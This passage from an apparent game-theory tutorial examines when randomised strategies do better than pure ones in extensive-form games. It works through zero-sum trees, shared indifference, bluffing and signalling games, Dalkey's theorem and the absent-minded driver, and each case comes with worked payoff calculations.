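The argument no longer holds under absentmindedness, because a player who meets the same information set twice contributes two factors to the product. In the version of the absentminded driver game in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), every pure strategy gives the only player 0, but exiting with probability 1/2 gives 1/4.

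### Two players and any threat

With two players who see every move, interests can differ in any way, and deterministic play still does as well as randomising if threats need not be credible. For every Nash equilibrium of such a finite tree, with or without chance moves, there is a pure Nash equilibrium that gives each player at least as much. We can build it from the original:

1. At each point that play can reach, if the mover randomises, keep the action that gives the other player the highest expected payoff and drop the rest.
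2. Do this along every branch of every chance move.
3. If a player leaves this plan, have the other player switch to a pure strategy that holds the deviator to the punishment value from that point on.

Steps 1 and 2 cannot make either player worse off. This is because they use the same replacement that removed random choices from the path of play in two-player subgame-perfect equilibria. Chance moves only average the payoffs, so both players expect at least as much as before at every point on the remaining paths.

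Step 3 makes deviations unprofitable. In the original equilibrium, each player expected at least their punishment value at every point that play could reach, or they would have gained by deviating. They still expect at least that much, and a deviation brings them at most the punishment value. The threats don't need randomisation either, because the punisher sees the deviation at once and backward induction gives a pure strategy that is as harsh as any random one.

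In one game with a chance move, player 2 can take (1, 2) or pass. After a pass, a fair coin either ends the game at (0, 4) or lets player 1 choose between (4, 0) and (4, 6). If player 1 chooses each with equal probability, passing gives the players 2 and 3.5 on average, so player 2 passes. If player 1 always chooses (4, 6), player 2 still passes and the averages become 2 and 5. No pure equilibrium gives exactly (2, 3.5), so randomising adds possible payoffs, but a pure equilibrium is at least as good for both players. The result therefore holds for the total payoff and for any other measure that never falls when a player's payoff rises, such as the payoff of the worse-off player.

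With three players, step 1 no longer works, because the other two may want opposite things, as in the entry game. Punishment still works, because any number of players can hold a deviator to the punishment value with pure strategies if everyone sees every move.

If threats must be credible, step 3 fails instead, because the punisher may have to act against their own interest, which subgame perfection rules out. In the five-move game, a deterministic threat supports (2, H) as a Nash equilibrium, but a credible threat has to be randomised.

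Perfect information matters too, because players can punish only the deviations they see. The card game has two players and no pure equilibrium.

### When one player's gain is the other's loss

In a two-player zero-sum tree with perfect information, players never need to randomise, even to make their threats credible. They may still randomise between equally good moves, but this doesn't change either player's expected payoff.

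The precise result is the no-mixing property. We can start from any subgame-perfect equilibrium in which players randomise and, at every decision point, make the player always choose one of the actions they were playing with positive probability. Whichever actions we choose, the result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium with the same expected payoffs. This is much stronger than the claim that some pure equilibrium does as well.

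For finite trees, the proof works backwards from the last decision points. At such a point, all the best actions give the mover the same payoff. The opponent's payoff is the negative of the mover's, so it is also the same whichever best action the mover chooses. We can therefore replace the decision point with a single value for each player and repeat the step further up the tree, taking averages at chance moves. Every point ends up with a single value for each player, so switching between best actions never changes which earlier actions are best.

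In one example, from a Chinese story, the general Tian Ji and the king each have three horses: best, middle and worst. Each of the king's horses beats Tian Ji's horse of the same rank but loses to any of his higher-ranked horses. They race three rounds, using each horse once, and whoever wins two rounds wins the match. The king must send out his horse first in every round, so Tian Ji can answer the best horse with his worst, the middle with his best and the worst with his middle, which wins him two rounds.

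The king loses with any of the six possible orders, so he is indifferent between them and may draw one at random. Tian Ji has exactly one winning reply at each step. The king's random draw makes the races less predictable but doesn't change the result, so a fixed order is just as good. Similarly, a chess player in a subgame-perfect equilibrium gains nothing by randomising.

The no-mixing property extends to games with a continuum of choices, such as offers in bargaining over a dollar. In these games, the property also helps to show that a pure equilibrium exists, which is not guaranteed when the sum can vary.

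The property holds with chance moves because the payoffs are exact opposites, so two gambles with the same average for one player also have the same average for the other. It can fail if the players merely rank all outcomes in opposite orders. Suppose player 2 can take (0.5, 6) or pass, after which player 1 chooses between (1, 5) and a fair coin flip between (0, 10) and (2, 4). An outcome is better for one player exactly when it is worse for the other. Player 1 gets 1 on average either way, but player 2 gets 5 from the first option and an average of 7 from the coin flip. If player 1 chooses between the two with equal probability, player 2 expects 6 from passing and so is willing to pass. If player 1 picks (1, 5) for certain, player 2 would rather take the 6, so passing followed by (1, 5) is not an equilibrium.

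### When indifference is always shared

The zero-sum proof uses opposed interests only to show that if one player is indifferent between two end points, the other is too. We can assume this directly, without requiring the game to be zero-sum. A tree satisfies the no-indifference condition if any two end points that give one player the same payoff also give every other player the same payoff. The name is a little misleading, because the condition allows indifference as long as all players share it.

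In a finite tree with perfect information and no chance moves, this condition is enough for any number of players. At a last decision point, the mover can mix only between end points that give the mover the same payoff. By the condition, every other player is also indifferent between them, so the decision point gives each player a single payoff. We replace it with an end point that has those payoffs. The smaller tree still satisfies the condition, because all its payoffs come from the original tree, so we can repeat the step. All subgame-perfect equilibria, randomised or not, therefore have the same payoffs, and the no-mixing property holds.

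Voting in turn is a natural case where deterministic play can be enough. Suppose five committee members vote one after another in public for one of three candidates, a fixed rule settles tied votes, and each member cares only about who wins and strictly ranks the candidates. The tree has 3⁵ = 243 end points but only three different lists of payoffs, one for each possible winner. If two end points are equally good for one member, they have the same winner and are equally good for everyone. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium therefore elects the same candidate. This is no longer guaranteed if one member is indifferent between two candidates and the others are not.

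*A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) uses a weaker condition, transference of decisionmaker indifference. It applies only to outcomes that a player can switch between by changing only their own strategy. In a game tree, these are end points whose paths separate at one of that player's moves. Apt and Simon prove that, under this condition, all pure subgame-perfect equilibria have the same payoffs. The argument above extends the result to randomised equilibria, because the player moving at a decision point compares only paths that separate there.

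Shared indifference also makes randomising unnecessary in Nash equilibria with non-credible threats. We start with the last random choices that can occur in play. Each action the mover might pick there leads to a single end point. The mover is indifferent between these end points, so everyone is, and we can keep any one of the actions. We repeat this towards the start until a single path remains, with the same payoffs as the random equilibrium. Pure punishments like those used for two players then deter every deviation. The argument works for any number of players because, under shared indifference, the choice between tied actions favours no one.

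### When there are no ties at all

The simplest way to satisfy the condition is to have no ties. Apt and Simon call a game "without relevant ties" if, at each decision point, the player moving gets a different payoff at every end point that can still be reached. A player's tie between two end points doesn't count if another player's earlier choice separates them.

A finite game tree with perfect information and no chance moves has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, with no random choice in it, if no player gets the same payoff at two different end points. The player at a last decision point has one best action and would lose by giving any probability to another. One level up, each action therefore leads to a definite end point. The payoffs at these end points differ for the player who moves, so that player also has one best action. The same reasoning applies at every earlier decision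 point.

Deterministic play is enough when no player has the same payoff at any two end points, but the result can still be bad for everyone. Apt and Simon give a six-move centipede game with this property, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. Stopping at moves 1 to 6 gives (1, 0), (0, 2), (3, 1), (2, 4), (5, 3) and (4, 6), and continuing to the end gives (6, 5). At the last move, player 2 prefers 6 to 5 and stops. Player 1 therefore stops one move earlier to get 5 instead of 4, and so on back to the start, where player 1 stops at once. The total payoff is 1, compared with 11 if both players always continue. This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium even when players can randomise, so the randomisation gap is zero.

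A slight change in payoffs can break a tie. If (0, 3) in the five-move game gave player 1 slightly more than 0, player 1 would choose it for certain, and the only subgame-perfect equilibrium would have a total of 4. If (0, 1) gave player 1 slightly more instead, the total would be about 6. In either case, the equilibrium with a total of 2 + H disappears.

Ties are common in games with few possible scores, such as the card game Oh Hell. The four-card trees that Littman and colleagues tested had about 10,000 nodes but only six different payoffs for each player.

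### Chance moves and endless play

Comparing end points is not enough when the tree contains chance moves, because two gambles can have equal averages even if no two end points have equal payoffs. For example, suppose we replace the end point (0, 1) in the five-move game with a fair coin flip between (−0.5, 1.2) and (0.5, 0.8), and leave everything else as it is. The tree now has seven end points, and neither player gets the same payoff at any two of them, so the no-indifference condition holds.

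At the last move, however, player 1 still gets 0 on average from either the coin flip or (0, 3), while player 2 gets 1 on average from the coin flip and 3 from (0, 3). The earlier calculations therefore stay the same, and the best subgame-perfect equilibrium still needs player 1 to randomise. To rule this out, we would have to exclude ties between expected payoffs, or assume that when two options give one player the same expected payoff, they do so for every player.

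In endless games, the players' own random choices can create the same problem, even without chance moves. Suppose two players take turns deciding whether to stop. If player 1 stops at the first turn, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 3.5. At later turns, the player who stops still gets the smaller amount and the other player gets the larger, but both amounts halve each turn. If nobody ever stops, both get 0. No two outcomes give a player the same payoff.

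In one subgame-perfect equilibrium, each player stops with probability 1/2 at every turn. Stopping at the first turn gives player 1 a payoff of 1. If player 1 waits, player 2 stops at the next turn half the time, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1.75. Otherwise player 1 faces the same choice again with a quarter of the original amounts, which is worth 0.25. The average is

1/2 × 1.75 + 1/2 × 0.25 = 1,

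so player 1 is indifferent, and the same calculation applies at every later turn. But we cannot pick freely from these random choices. If both players would always stop, player 1 should wait for 1.75. If neither would ever stop, each should stop at once.

The proof for finite trees starts from the last random choice, so it fails here because there isn't one. A player who waits faces a gamble over who stops later, and that gamble can be exactly as good as stopping even if none of its individual outcomes is equal in value to stopping.

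The waiting game has two pure subgame-perfect equilibria. In each, one player always stops and the other never does. The better one has a total of 4.5, compared with 3 for the random equilibrium, so the best equilibrium is deterministic. Adding two players can reverse this. Suppose the waiting game starts only if players 3 and 4 agree to it in turn. Either can refuse and take 0.2, which leaves the others with 0. If the game goes ahead, player 3 gets 1 if player 1 is the one who stops, and player 4 gets 1 if player 2 is.

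In a pure equilibrium of the waiting game, players 3 and 4 know in advance who will stop, and one of them will get nothing. If that is player 3, player 3 refuses. If it is player 4, player 4 would refuse, so player 3 refuses first. The total is 0.2 in both cases. If players 1 and 2 randomise, there is a 2/3 chance that player 1 is the one who stops and a 1/3 chance that it is player 2. Both probabilities exceed 0.2, so players 3 and 4 agree, and the total is 3 + 1 = 4. These extra payoffs contain ties, but small changes to them remove every tie without changing the choices.

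### A fixed total or a single pure result

The zero-sum result does not extend to three players whose payoffs always add up to the same amount. Suppose we modify the game in which player 3 awards a prize worth 1, and players 1 and 2 can each leave beforehand with 0.4. Player 3 now gets 0.6 if someone leaves and 0 if both stay, so the total is always 1. If player 3 flips a fair coin to pick the winner, players 1 and 2 still stay, and the expected payoffs are (0.5, 0.5, 0). If the winner is certain, player 1 still leaves first, so every pure subgame-perfect equilibrium gives (0.4, 0, 0.6).

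The total payoff is fixed here, so randomising cannot raise it. Randomising does determine each player's share, and no pure subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the same payoffs as the random one. When the total is fixed and there are two players, if one is indifferent between two outcomes, so is the other, but with three players, one can be indifferent while the other two prefer opposite outcomes.

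The prize game also shows that a tree with only one pure equilibrium result can have a random equilibrium with a different result. This can happen with two players too. We can add an opening move to the five-move game, where player 2 either takes (0, 2.5) or lets the game begin. The two pure subgame-perfect equilibria of the original game give player 2 either 2 or 1, so player 2 takes 2.5 in both cases, and the only pure result has a total of 2.5. In the randomised equilibrium, player 2 expects H and lets the game begin. For H = 10, the total is 12.

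Backward induction gives the same answer for every deterministic way of breaking the tie, but this doesn't rule out a better random equilibrium. Ruling one out requires checking the payoffs further down the tree, where player 1's tie still matters to player 2.

The table lists each condition with the kind of equilibrium it covers. All the trees are finite, and the trees in every row after the first have perfect information.

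| Condition | Chance moves allowed? | Equilibrium concept | Is a pure equilibrium always among the best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same payoff for all players, no absentmindedness | Yes | Nash or subgame-perfect | Yes |
| Two players | Yes | Nash | Yes, and for every random equilibrium a pure one is at least as good for both |
| Two players | Yes | Subgame-perfect | No: the five-move game |
| Three or more players | Yes | Nash or subgame-perfect | No: the entry game |
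| Two players, zero-sum | Yes | Subgame-perfect | Yes, and any selection from a random equilibrium works |
| Indifference always shared | No | Nash or subgame-perfect | Yes |
| Indifference shared between end points only | Yes | Subgame-perfect | No: the five-move game with a coin flip at the end |
| No relevant ties | No | Subgame-perfect | Yes, and it is the only equilibrium |
| Only one pure equilibrium result | No | Subgame-perfect | No: the five-move game with an extra first move |

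## What changes when moves or information are hidden?

In the entry game and the five-move game, a random choice matters because it gives another player an average payoff that no non-random choice would give. When something is hidden, such as a card from an opponent or a worker's effort from an employer, randomising can also stop the other player from working out what a player has done or knows.

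### Being unpredictable

In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin showing heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If player 2 sees player 1's coin first, player 2 always wins, and player 1 gains nothing by choosing at random. If neither player sees the other's coin before choosing, a player whose choice the opponent can predict still loses, but a player who tosses the coin guarantees an average payoff of 0.

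Aumann (1960), in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, separates randomising to hide a choice from randomising to average payoffs. In his example, player 1 can take (2, 1) or let player 2 choose between (6, 0) and (0, 6). If player 2 chooses each half the time, both players average 3, which is better for both than (2, 1). This is not an equilibrium of the game played once, because player 2 would choose (0, 6). Aumann is considering a long series of plays, and he points out that player 2 could achieve the same averages without randomising. Player 2 could announce in advance that the two choices will alternate, and player 1 would behave no differently, whereas a player who announced such a schedule in matching pennies would lose every round.

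Only the result of the random draw has to stay secret, because knowing that a coin is fair doesn't help an opponent.

### The one-card bluffing game

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, even with hidden information, so no equilibrium is better than another. Suppose the players use s and s′ in one equilibrium and t and t′ in another. Player 1 cannot gain by switching from s to t against s′, so (s, s′) gives player 1 at least as much as (t, s′). Player 2 cannot gain by switching from t′ to s′ against t, and the payoffs always total 0, so (t, s′) gives player 1 at least as much as (t, t′). The first equilibrium is therefore at least as good for player 1 as the second, and the same argument with the equilibria swapped shows that they are equal. For example, Kuhn's three-card poker game has infinitely many equilibria, and the first player loses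 an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand in all of them.

In such games, it is useful to ask how much a player can guarantee. The one-card bluffing game, which *Game Theory* (Slantchev, 2008) calls Myerson's card game, differs in one rule from the card game in the first section. As before, player 1 sees a card that is equally likely to win or lose and may raise the stake from 1 to 2. If player 1 raises, player 2 either meets the raise or passes and loses 1. If player 1 does not raise, the card decides who wins 1, whereas in the earlier game player 1 lost 1 even with the winning card.

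Player 1 has four pure strategies. Their average payoffs to player 1 are:

| Player 1 raises on | If player 2 meets | If player 2 passes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cards | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The winning card only | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| The losing card only | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| Neither card | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No pure strategy guarantees more than 0. Now let player 1 always raise on the winning card and bluff on the losing one with probability r. If player 2 meets, player 1 averages

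1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × [−2r − (1 − r)] = (1 − r)/2.

If player 2 passes, the average is

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × [r − (1 − r)] = r.

More bluffing lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at r = 1/3. This guarantees player 1 an average of 1/3 whatever player 2 does.

Player 2 has only two pure reply rules. If player 2 meets every raise, player 1 raises only with the winning card and averages 1/2. If player 2 always passes, player 1 always raises and averages 1. Player 2 thus loses at least 1/2 on average with either rule. If player 2 meets two-thirds of raises, as in the earlier game, player 1 averages 1/3 with or without bluffing and cannot do better.

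With pure strategies, then, player 1 can guarantee at most 0, and player 2 can hold player 1 to no lower than 1/2. Because these values differ, the game has no pure equilibrium. In a pure equilibrium of a zero-sum game, player 1's strategy guarantees the equilibrium payoff and player 2's strategy prevents player 1 from getting more, so the two values would be equal.

When player 2 meets two-thirds of raises, bluffing with a losing card gives player 1 an average of −1, the same as not raising. Bluffing helps player 1 because it gives player 2 a reason to meet raises, so the winning card earns an average of 5/3. If player 1 never bluffed, player 2 would pass on every raise and the winning card would earn only 1.

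Player 1 gains from seeing the card only by randomising. If neither player saw it, player 2 could meet every raise and hold player 1 to an average of 0. If both saw it, player 2 would meet raises on losing cards and pass on winning ones, and the average would again be 0. When only player 1 sees the card, a deterministic strategy still guarantees no more than 0. Bluffing on a fixed schedule doesn't help, because a player 2 who knows the schedule can meet raises in the rounds when player 1 would raise on either card and pass in the others, which keeps player 1's average at 0 in both kinds of round.

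### When the only pure equilibrium is poor

Hidden moves can also raise the total payoff of the best equilibrium. In the H-T-S game, two players choose H, T or S without seeing each other's choice. Player 1's choice is on the left and player 2's is at the top:

| | H | T | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | (M, 0) | (0, M) | (0, 0) |
| **T** | (0, M) | (M, 0) | (0, 0) |
| **S** | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

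H and T are the two choices in a game of matching pennies for a prize worth M > 2. S is a small joint project that rewards the players only if both choose it.

If both players choose S, neither gains by switching, so this is a pure equilibrium, with a total of 2. It is the only one, because if neither player chooses S, the loser could win the prize by switching between H and T, and if only one chooses S, that player could win the prize by choosing H or T instead.

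Suppose instead that both players toss a fair coin between H and T. Each wins the prize half the time and expects M/2, while switching to S would give 0. This is an equilibrium with a total of M, so the randomisation gap is M − 2 and has no upper limit. In the one other equilibrium, both players choose H and T with probability 1/(M + 2) each and S otherwise, which gives a total of 2M/(M + 2), less than 2.

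With perfect information, two players never need a random choice on the path of play to reach the best subgame-perfect equilibrium, because the indifferent player can choose the action that the other player prefers. This argument fails here because player 1's move is hidden. Player 1 is indifferent between H and T as long as player 2 randomises, but if player 1 settles on H, player 2 stops randomising and chooses T. Player 2 responds to the probability of player 1's move instead of the action itself, so player 1 cannot change that probability without changing what player 2 does.

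The coin flips in the H-T-S game also don't reduce the total payoff, because all four combinations of H and T have a total of M. The randomness only decides who gets it. In the entry game, the flip sometimes leads to the outcome with the lower total.

Now let player 2 see player 1's choice before moving. Player 2 answers H with T, T with H, and S with S. Each reply is strictly best, so player 1 gets 0 from H or T and 1 from S. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium gives (1, 1), even if both players may randomise. The best subgame-perfect totals are:

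| | Pure strategies only | Randomising allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player sees the other's choice | 2 | M |
| Player 2 sees player 1's choice | 2 | 2 |

The players need both secrecy and randomising to reach M. The draws must also be private, whether each player makes their own or a mediator makes them and tells each player only their own part. Player 2 does worse with more information. With M = 10, player 2 expects 5 when player 1's choice is hidden and gets 1 when it is visible, so player 2 would give up as much as 4 to avoid seeing the choice, provided that player 1 knew player 2 couldn't see it.

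If moves are visible and threats need not be credible, the game has a pure Nash equilibrium with a total payoff of M. Player 2 threatens to answer S with H, so player 1 gets 0 from either move and is willing to choose H. Player 2 then answers with T and takes the whole prize. The threat is not credible because player 2 would lose the 1 from the joint project by carrying it out.

Dubey and Kaneko (1983), in *Information Patterns and Nash Equilibria in Extensive Games*, prove that if a game has no chance moves, every outcome of a pure Nash equilibrium remains one when the players learn more about each other's moves. New ones usually appear as well. In the H-T-S game, (1, 1) survives and (0, M) is new. A pure equilibrium survives because players who already expect the others to follow it learn nothing new from the extra information. The randomised equilibrium of the H-T-S game does not survive,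 because player 2 cannot predict how player 1's coin will land and would act on seeing it.

The result needs the condition on chance moves because seeing a chance move gives a player new information even in a pure equilibrium. In the one-card bluffing game, if neither player sees the card, there is a pure equilibrium in which player 1 always raises and player 2 always meets. Once player 1 can see the card, the game has no pure equilibrium.

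The new equilibria rely on other players noticing a deviation. Dubey and Kaneko show this with an example of 1,000 players, in which the first 500 each pick a number from 0 to 1 and the rest then learn only which band of width ten contains the sum. If the sum is 145, no single player can move it out of the band from 140 to 150, so nobody can make a threat that depends on what one of these players did. An equilibrium with such a sum would also be an equilibrium if the second group learned nothing.

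### Which information patterns guarantee a pure equilibrium?

With perfect information, a finite tree has a pure equilibrium whatever its payoffs. Norman Dalkey showed in 1953 that hardly any other pattern of information guarantees this. In *Complete inflation and perfect recall in extensive games*, Okada (1987) derives from Dalkey's theorem that a game with perfect recall and no chance moves is guaranteed a pure equilibrium, whatever its payoffs, if and only if every player has perfect information.

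Backward induction proves the "if" half. For the other half, suppose player 2 has an information set that contains two points, x and y, and offers at least two actions, c and d. The paths to x and y separate at some earlier move. It cannot be a chance move, because there are none. It cannot be player 2's own move either, because player 2 would remember it and could tell x from y. So another player, say player 1, makes the move that separates them. We can then choose payoffs that leave no pure equilibrium:

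- If c follows x or d follows y, player 2 gets 1, player 1 gets −1 and everyone else gets 0.
- If d follows x or c follows y, player 1 gets 1, player 2 gets −1 and everyone else gets 0.
- If play ends in any other way, the player who first left these paths gets −2 and everyone else gets 0.

In any combination of pure strategies, some player gains by deviating, because a single hidden move is enough to build matching pennies into the tree. If play leaves the paths, the player who left them can get at least −1 by staying on them. If play reaches x or y, either player 1 or player 2 gets −1. If it is player 2, player 2 can win by switching between c and d. If it is player 1, player 1 can head for the other point, which brings 1 if play arrives there and 0 if someone else leaves the path on the way.

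The "only if" half fails when there are chance moves because their outcomes can be hidden from every player. If neither player sees the card in the bluffing game, the tree has imperfect information, but we can move the deal to the end without changing the players' strategies or expected payoffs. The new tree has perfect information, so it has a pure equilibrium whatever the payoffs.

Dalkey's theorem also covers players who forget. A player who planned to go left at the first move can infer from the plan that they went left, even if they do not remember doing so. Splitting the information sets wherever a player's own plan supplies the missing information produces the game's complete inflation. Birch (1955), in *On games with almost complete information*, credits Dalkey, Otter and Dunne with proving that a game has a pure equilibrium if, in its complete inflation, every player has complete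 information about every other player. Okada adds that perfect recall leaves nothing to fill in, which is why the simple statement does not mention inflation. For games without chance moves, *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* (1994) shows that the guarantee also requires each player to remember enough that they can make up for anything they forget by using a mixed strategy.

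Dalkey's theorem is about what holds for all payoffs, so particular games with hidden moves can still have pure equilibria. For example, the friends who want to meet have a best equilibrium in pure strategies, although only one of them sees the weather. Perfect information guarantees that some equilibrium is pure, but the best one may still need randomisation. The entry game has perfect information and two pure equilibria, but its best equilibrium needs a coin flip.

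### Signals that reveal part of the truth

In a signalling game, a player with private information moves first, and another player sees the move but not the information. In Slantchev's example, player 1 has a wrapped book, either a game theory reference or a Star Trek manual, and can keep it or offer it to player 2. If player 1 keeps the book, both players get 0. If player 2 accepts it, player 1 gets 1, and player 2 gets 1 for the reference or 0 for the manual. If player 2 refuses it, player 1 gets −1, and player 2 gets 0 if it was the reference or −1 if it was the manual.

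In one Nash equilibrium, player 1 never offers a book and player 2 refuses every offer, even though player 2 would do better to accept whichever book is in the wrapping. Subgame perfection does not exclude this equilibrium, because any subgame smaller than the whole game would split player 2's information set. Slantchev therefore requires each player to hold a belief, meaning a probability for each point in an information set, and to choose the best action given that belief. Where play can reach the set, the belief must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule. Accepting is better for player 2 under every belief, so this requirement rules out the equilibrium without gifts. In the remaining equilibrium, player 1 offers both books and player 2 accepts.

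Randomising becomes useful if player 2 wants to refuse the bad book. Suppose the book is good with probability 1/3 and the payoffs from offering it are:

| | Player 2 accepts | Player 2 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Good book | (3, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Bad book | (1, −1) | (−1, 0) |

If player 2 always accepts, player 1 offers both books. Accepting is then worth 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3 to player 2, so player 2 should refuse. If player 2 always refuses, player 1 offers neither. In the only pure equilibrium outcome, therefore, no book changes hands and the payoffs total 0. Player 2's refusal is credible if player 2 believes that an unexpected gift is probably the bad book.

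Now suppose player 1 always offers the good book and offers the bad one half the time. Player 2 is then offered each kind with probability 1/3, so an offered book is equally likely to be good or bad. This makes player 2 indifferent between accepting and refusing, so player 2 can accept half the time. Offering the bad book then gives player 1 an average of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0, the same as keeping it. Offering the good one gives 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × (−1) = 1. Both players are choosing optimally, and the expected total is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, all of which goes to player 1.

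Game theorists call this partial revelation. A gift raises player 2's belief that the book is good from 1/3 to 1/2, while the absence of a gift shows that the book is bad. With a deterministic rule, player 1 would either offer both kinds of book and reveal nothing, or offer only one kind and reveal everything. Player 2 would refuse gifts if player 1 offered both kinds. If player 1 offered only good books, player 2 would accept every gift, so player 1 would start offering bad ones too. The bluffing game works similarly, since a raise increases the probability of a winning card from 1/2 to 3/4, which is just low enough that player 2 is willing to meet it.

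If at least half of the books were good, player 2 would accept every gift and no one would need to randomise. With only a third good, the players would do better if the gifts were unwrapped. Player 1 would then offer only good books, player 2 would accept them all, and the total would be 1/3 × 4 = 4/3. With wrapped gifts, randomising achieves a quarter of this total. In the H-T-S game, however, the players need secrecy to reach the best total.

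## What changes when a player forgets?

By Kuhn's theorem, mixed and behavioural strategies are equally powerful for a player with perfect recall. Without perfect recall, either kind can be better than the other. A forgetful player's best payoff can therefore take three different values, depending on whether the player uses a pure strategy, makes a single random draw before play, or makes separate draws during play.

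### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the example of a driver who sits in a bar at night and plans the trip home. The highway has two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. A driver who passes both spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and at each one the driver cannot remember whether they have already passed an exit. Both decision points are therefore in one information set, and the possibility of reaching that set twice in a single trip is called absentmindedness.

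A pure strategy fixes one action for the whole information set. The driver either exits at the first opportunity and gets 0, or continues both times and gets 1, so no pure strategy leads home. Choosing between these two plans at random in the bar doesn't help, because the expected payoff is still at most 1.

The driver can do better by making a new random draw at each exit. If the driver continues with probability p each time, they get home with probability p(1 − p) and reach the motel with probability p². The expected payoff is

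4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

A fair coin gives an expected payoff of 1.25. The best probability, p = 2/3, gives 4/3. If the motel is worth 0 instead of 1, both pure strategies earn 0, while randomising earns an expected 4p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1 at p = 1/2.

Without absentmindedness, the expected payoff would be a straight line in p, but the p² term makes it a curve that peaks between 0 and 1. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020) shows that every polynomial is the expected payoff of some one-player game of this kind, so the curve can have almost any shape.

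Absentmindedness can even make the randomisation gap negative, because the driver's random strategy is not an average of pure ones. Suppose an innkeeper, who makes no decisions, earns 10 if the driver stays at the motel. If only pure strategies are allowed, the driver continues both times and their total payoff is 11. If the driver may randomise, they continue with probability 2/3 each time and reach the motel with probability 4/9, so the total is 4/3 + 40/9, or about 5.8.

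### Second thoughts on the road

Piccione and Rubinstein call the example a paradox because the driver may want to change the plan on the way. Suppose the driver can use only pure strategies and plans to continue. On reaching an exit, they think it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving the highway is then worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, more than the 1 they get by continuing. The driver has learned nothing new, since they knew in the bar that they would reach an exit.

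Randomising does not remove the conflict. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so at any exit the probability that it is the first is 3/5. If the driver now picks a new probability p for this exit and any later one, the expected payoff is

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p).

This is highest at p = 1/3, so the driver would like to continue less often than planned. The only probability the driver would not want to revise in this way is 4/9, but this plan is worth only 32/27, or about 1.19, when evaluated in the bar.

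The calculation assumes that a change of mind at one exit also changes what the driver does at the other. Suppose instead that the driver treats the probability of continuing at the other exit as fixed at 2/3. Leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6, and continuing is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. The driver is indifferent, so has no reason to abandon the plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an optimal strategy always passes this second test, but they think neither way of reasoning is right in every case. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the driver faces different considerations in the bar and on the road, and that this is not inconsistent. The dispute doesn't affect the comparison of Nash equilibria, which depends only on whether a player could gain by choosing a different strategy before play. By that standard, continuing with probability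 2/3 is best.

### Forgetting without absentmindedness

The straight-line argument for players with identical payoffs also applies to a single decision maker who forgets but never reaches the same information set twice. Such a player does not need to randomise. Suppose a player picks L or R twice, forgets the first pick before making the second, and wins 1 if the picks match. Choosing by fair coin flips wins half the time, but planning to pick L both times always wins, because the player still knows the plan after forgetting the first pick.

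Piccione and Rubinstein credit the general result to a 1957 paper by John Isbell, and they also prove a converse. If a tree has absentmindedness, we can choose payoffs that make randomising strictly better. We take a path, such as the way home in the driver's problem, that passes through one information set twice and follows a different action each time. We set the payoff to 1 at the end of this path and 0 everywhere else. No pure strategy can follow the path, but any strategy that gives every action some probability will sometimes do so.

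### The forgetful guessing game

An opponent can make randomising useful even without absentmindedness. In the forgetful guessing game, a single draw before play is better than separate draws. Player 1 again picks L or R twice and forgets the first pick. Player 2 guesses L or R without seeing either pick. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the two picks agree and differ from the guess, and otherwise both get 0.

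If player 1 uses a pure strategy, player 2 can keep player 1's payoff at 0. If player 1 plans to pick L both times, player 2 guesses L, and if player 1 plans to pick R both times, player 2 guesses R. A plan with two different picks never wins.

With a behavioural strategy, player 1 picks L with probability x the first time and y the second time. If player 2 guesses R, player 1 wins with probability xy. If player 2 guesses L, player 1 wins with probability (1 − x)(1 − y). Two fair coins make both probabilities 1/4. No other choice guarantees more, because the product of the two probabilities is

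x(1 − x) × y(1 − y),

and neither x(1 − x) nor y(1 − y) can exceed 1/4. The product is therefore at most 1/16, so the smaller of the two probabilities is at most 1/4.

With a mixed strategy, player 1 tosses one coin before play to choose between "L both times" and "R both times". The picks always match, and they differ from player 2's guess half the time, whatever player 2 guesses, so player 1 guarantees 1/2. Player 1 can't guarantee more, because if player 2 guesses at random, the guess will be wrong half the time against any matching pair.

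| | Pure | Mixed | Behavioural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent-minded driver | 1 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Absent-minded driver, motel worth 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgetful guessing game (guarantee) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The driver needs to act differently at two points that look the same, which is possible only with a new random draw at each point. The player in the guessing game needs to be unpredictable to the opponent but consistent with their own earlier pick. Separate draws make the player unpredictable, but the two picks differ half the time.

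### Games with no equilibrium

The guessing game has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies. If player 2 guesses L more than half the time, player 1's only best response is to pick R both times, and player 2 should then guess R. The same argument rules out guessing R more than half the time. If player 2 guesses each side equally often, player 1 can win half the time by picking the same side twice. Because a behavioural strategy draws each pick separately, player 1 can be sure that the picks agree only by always picking L or always picking R, and player 2 should then guess that side.

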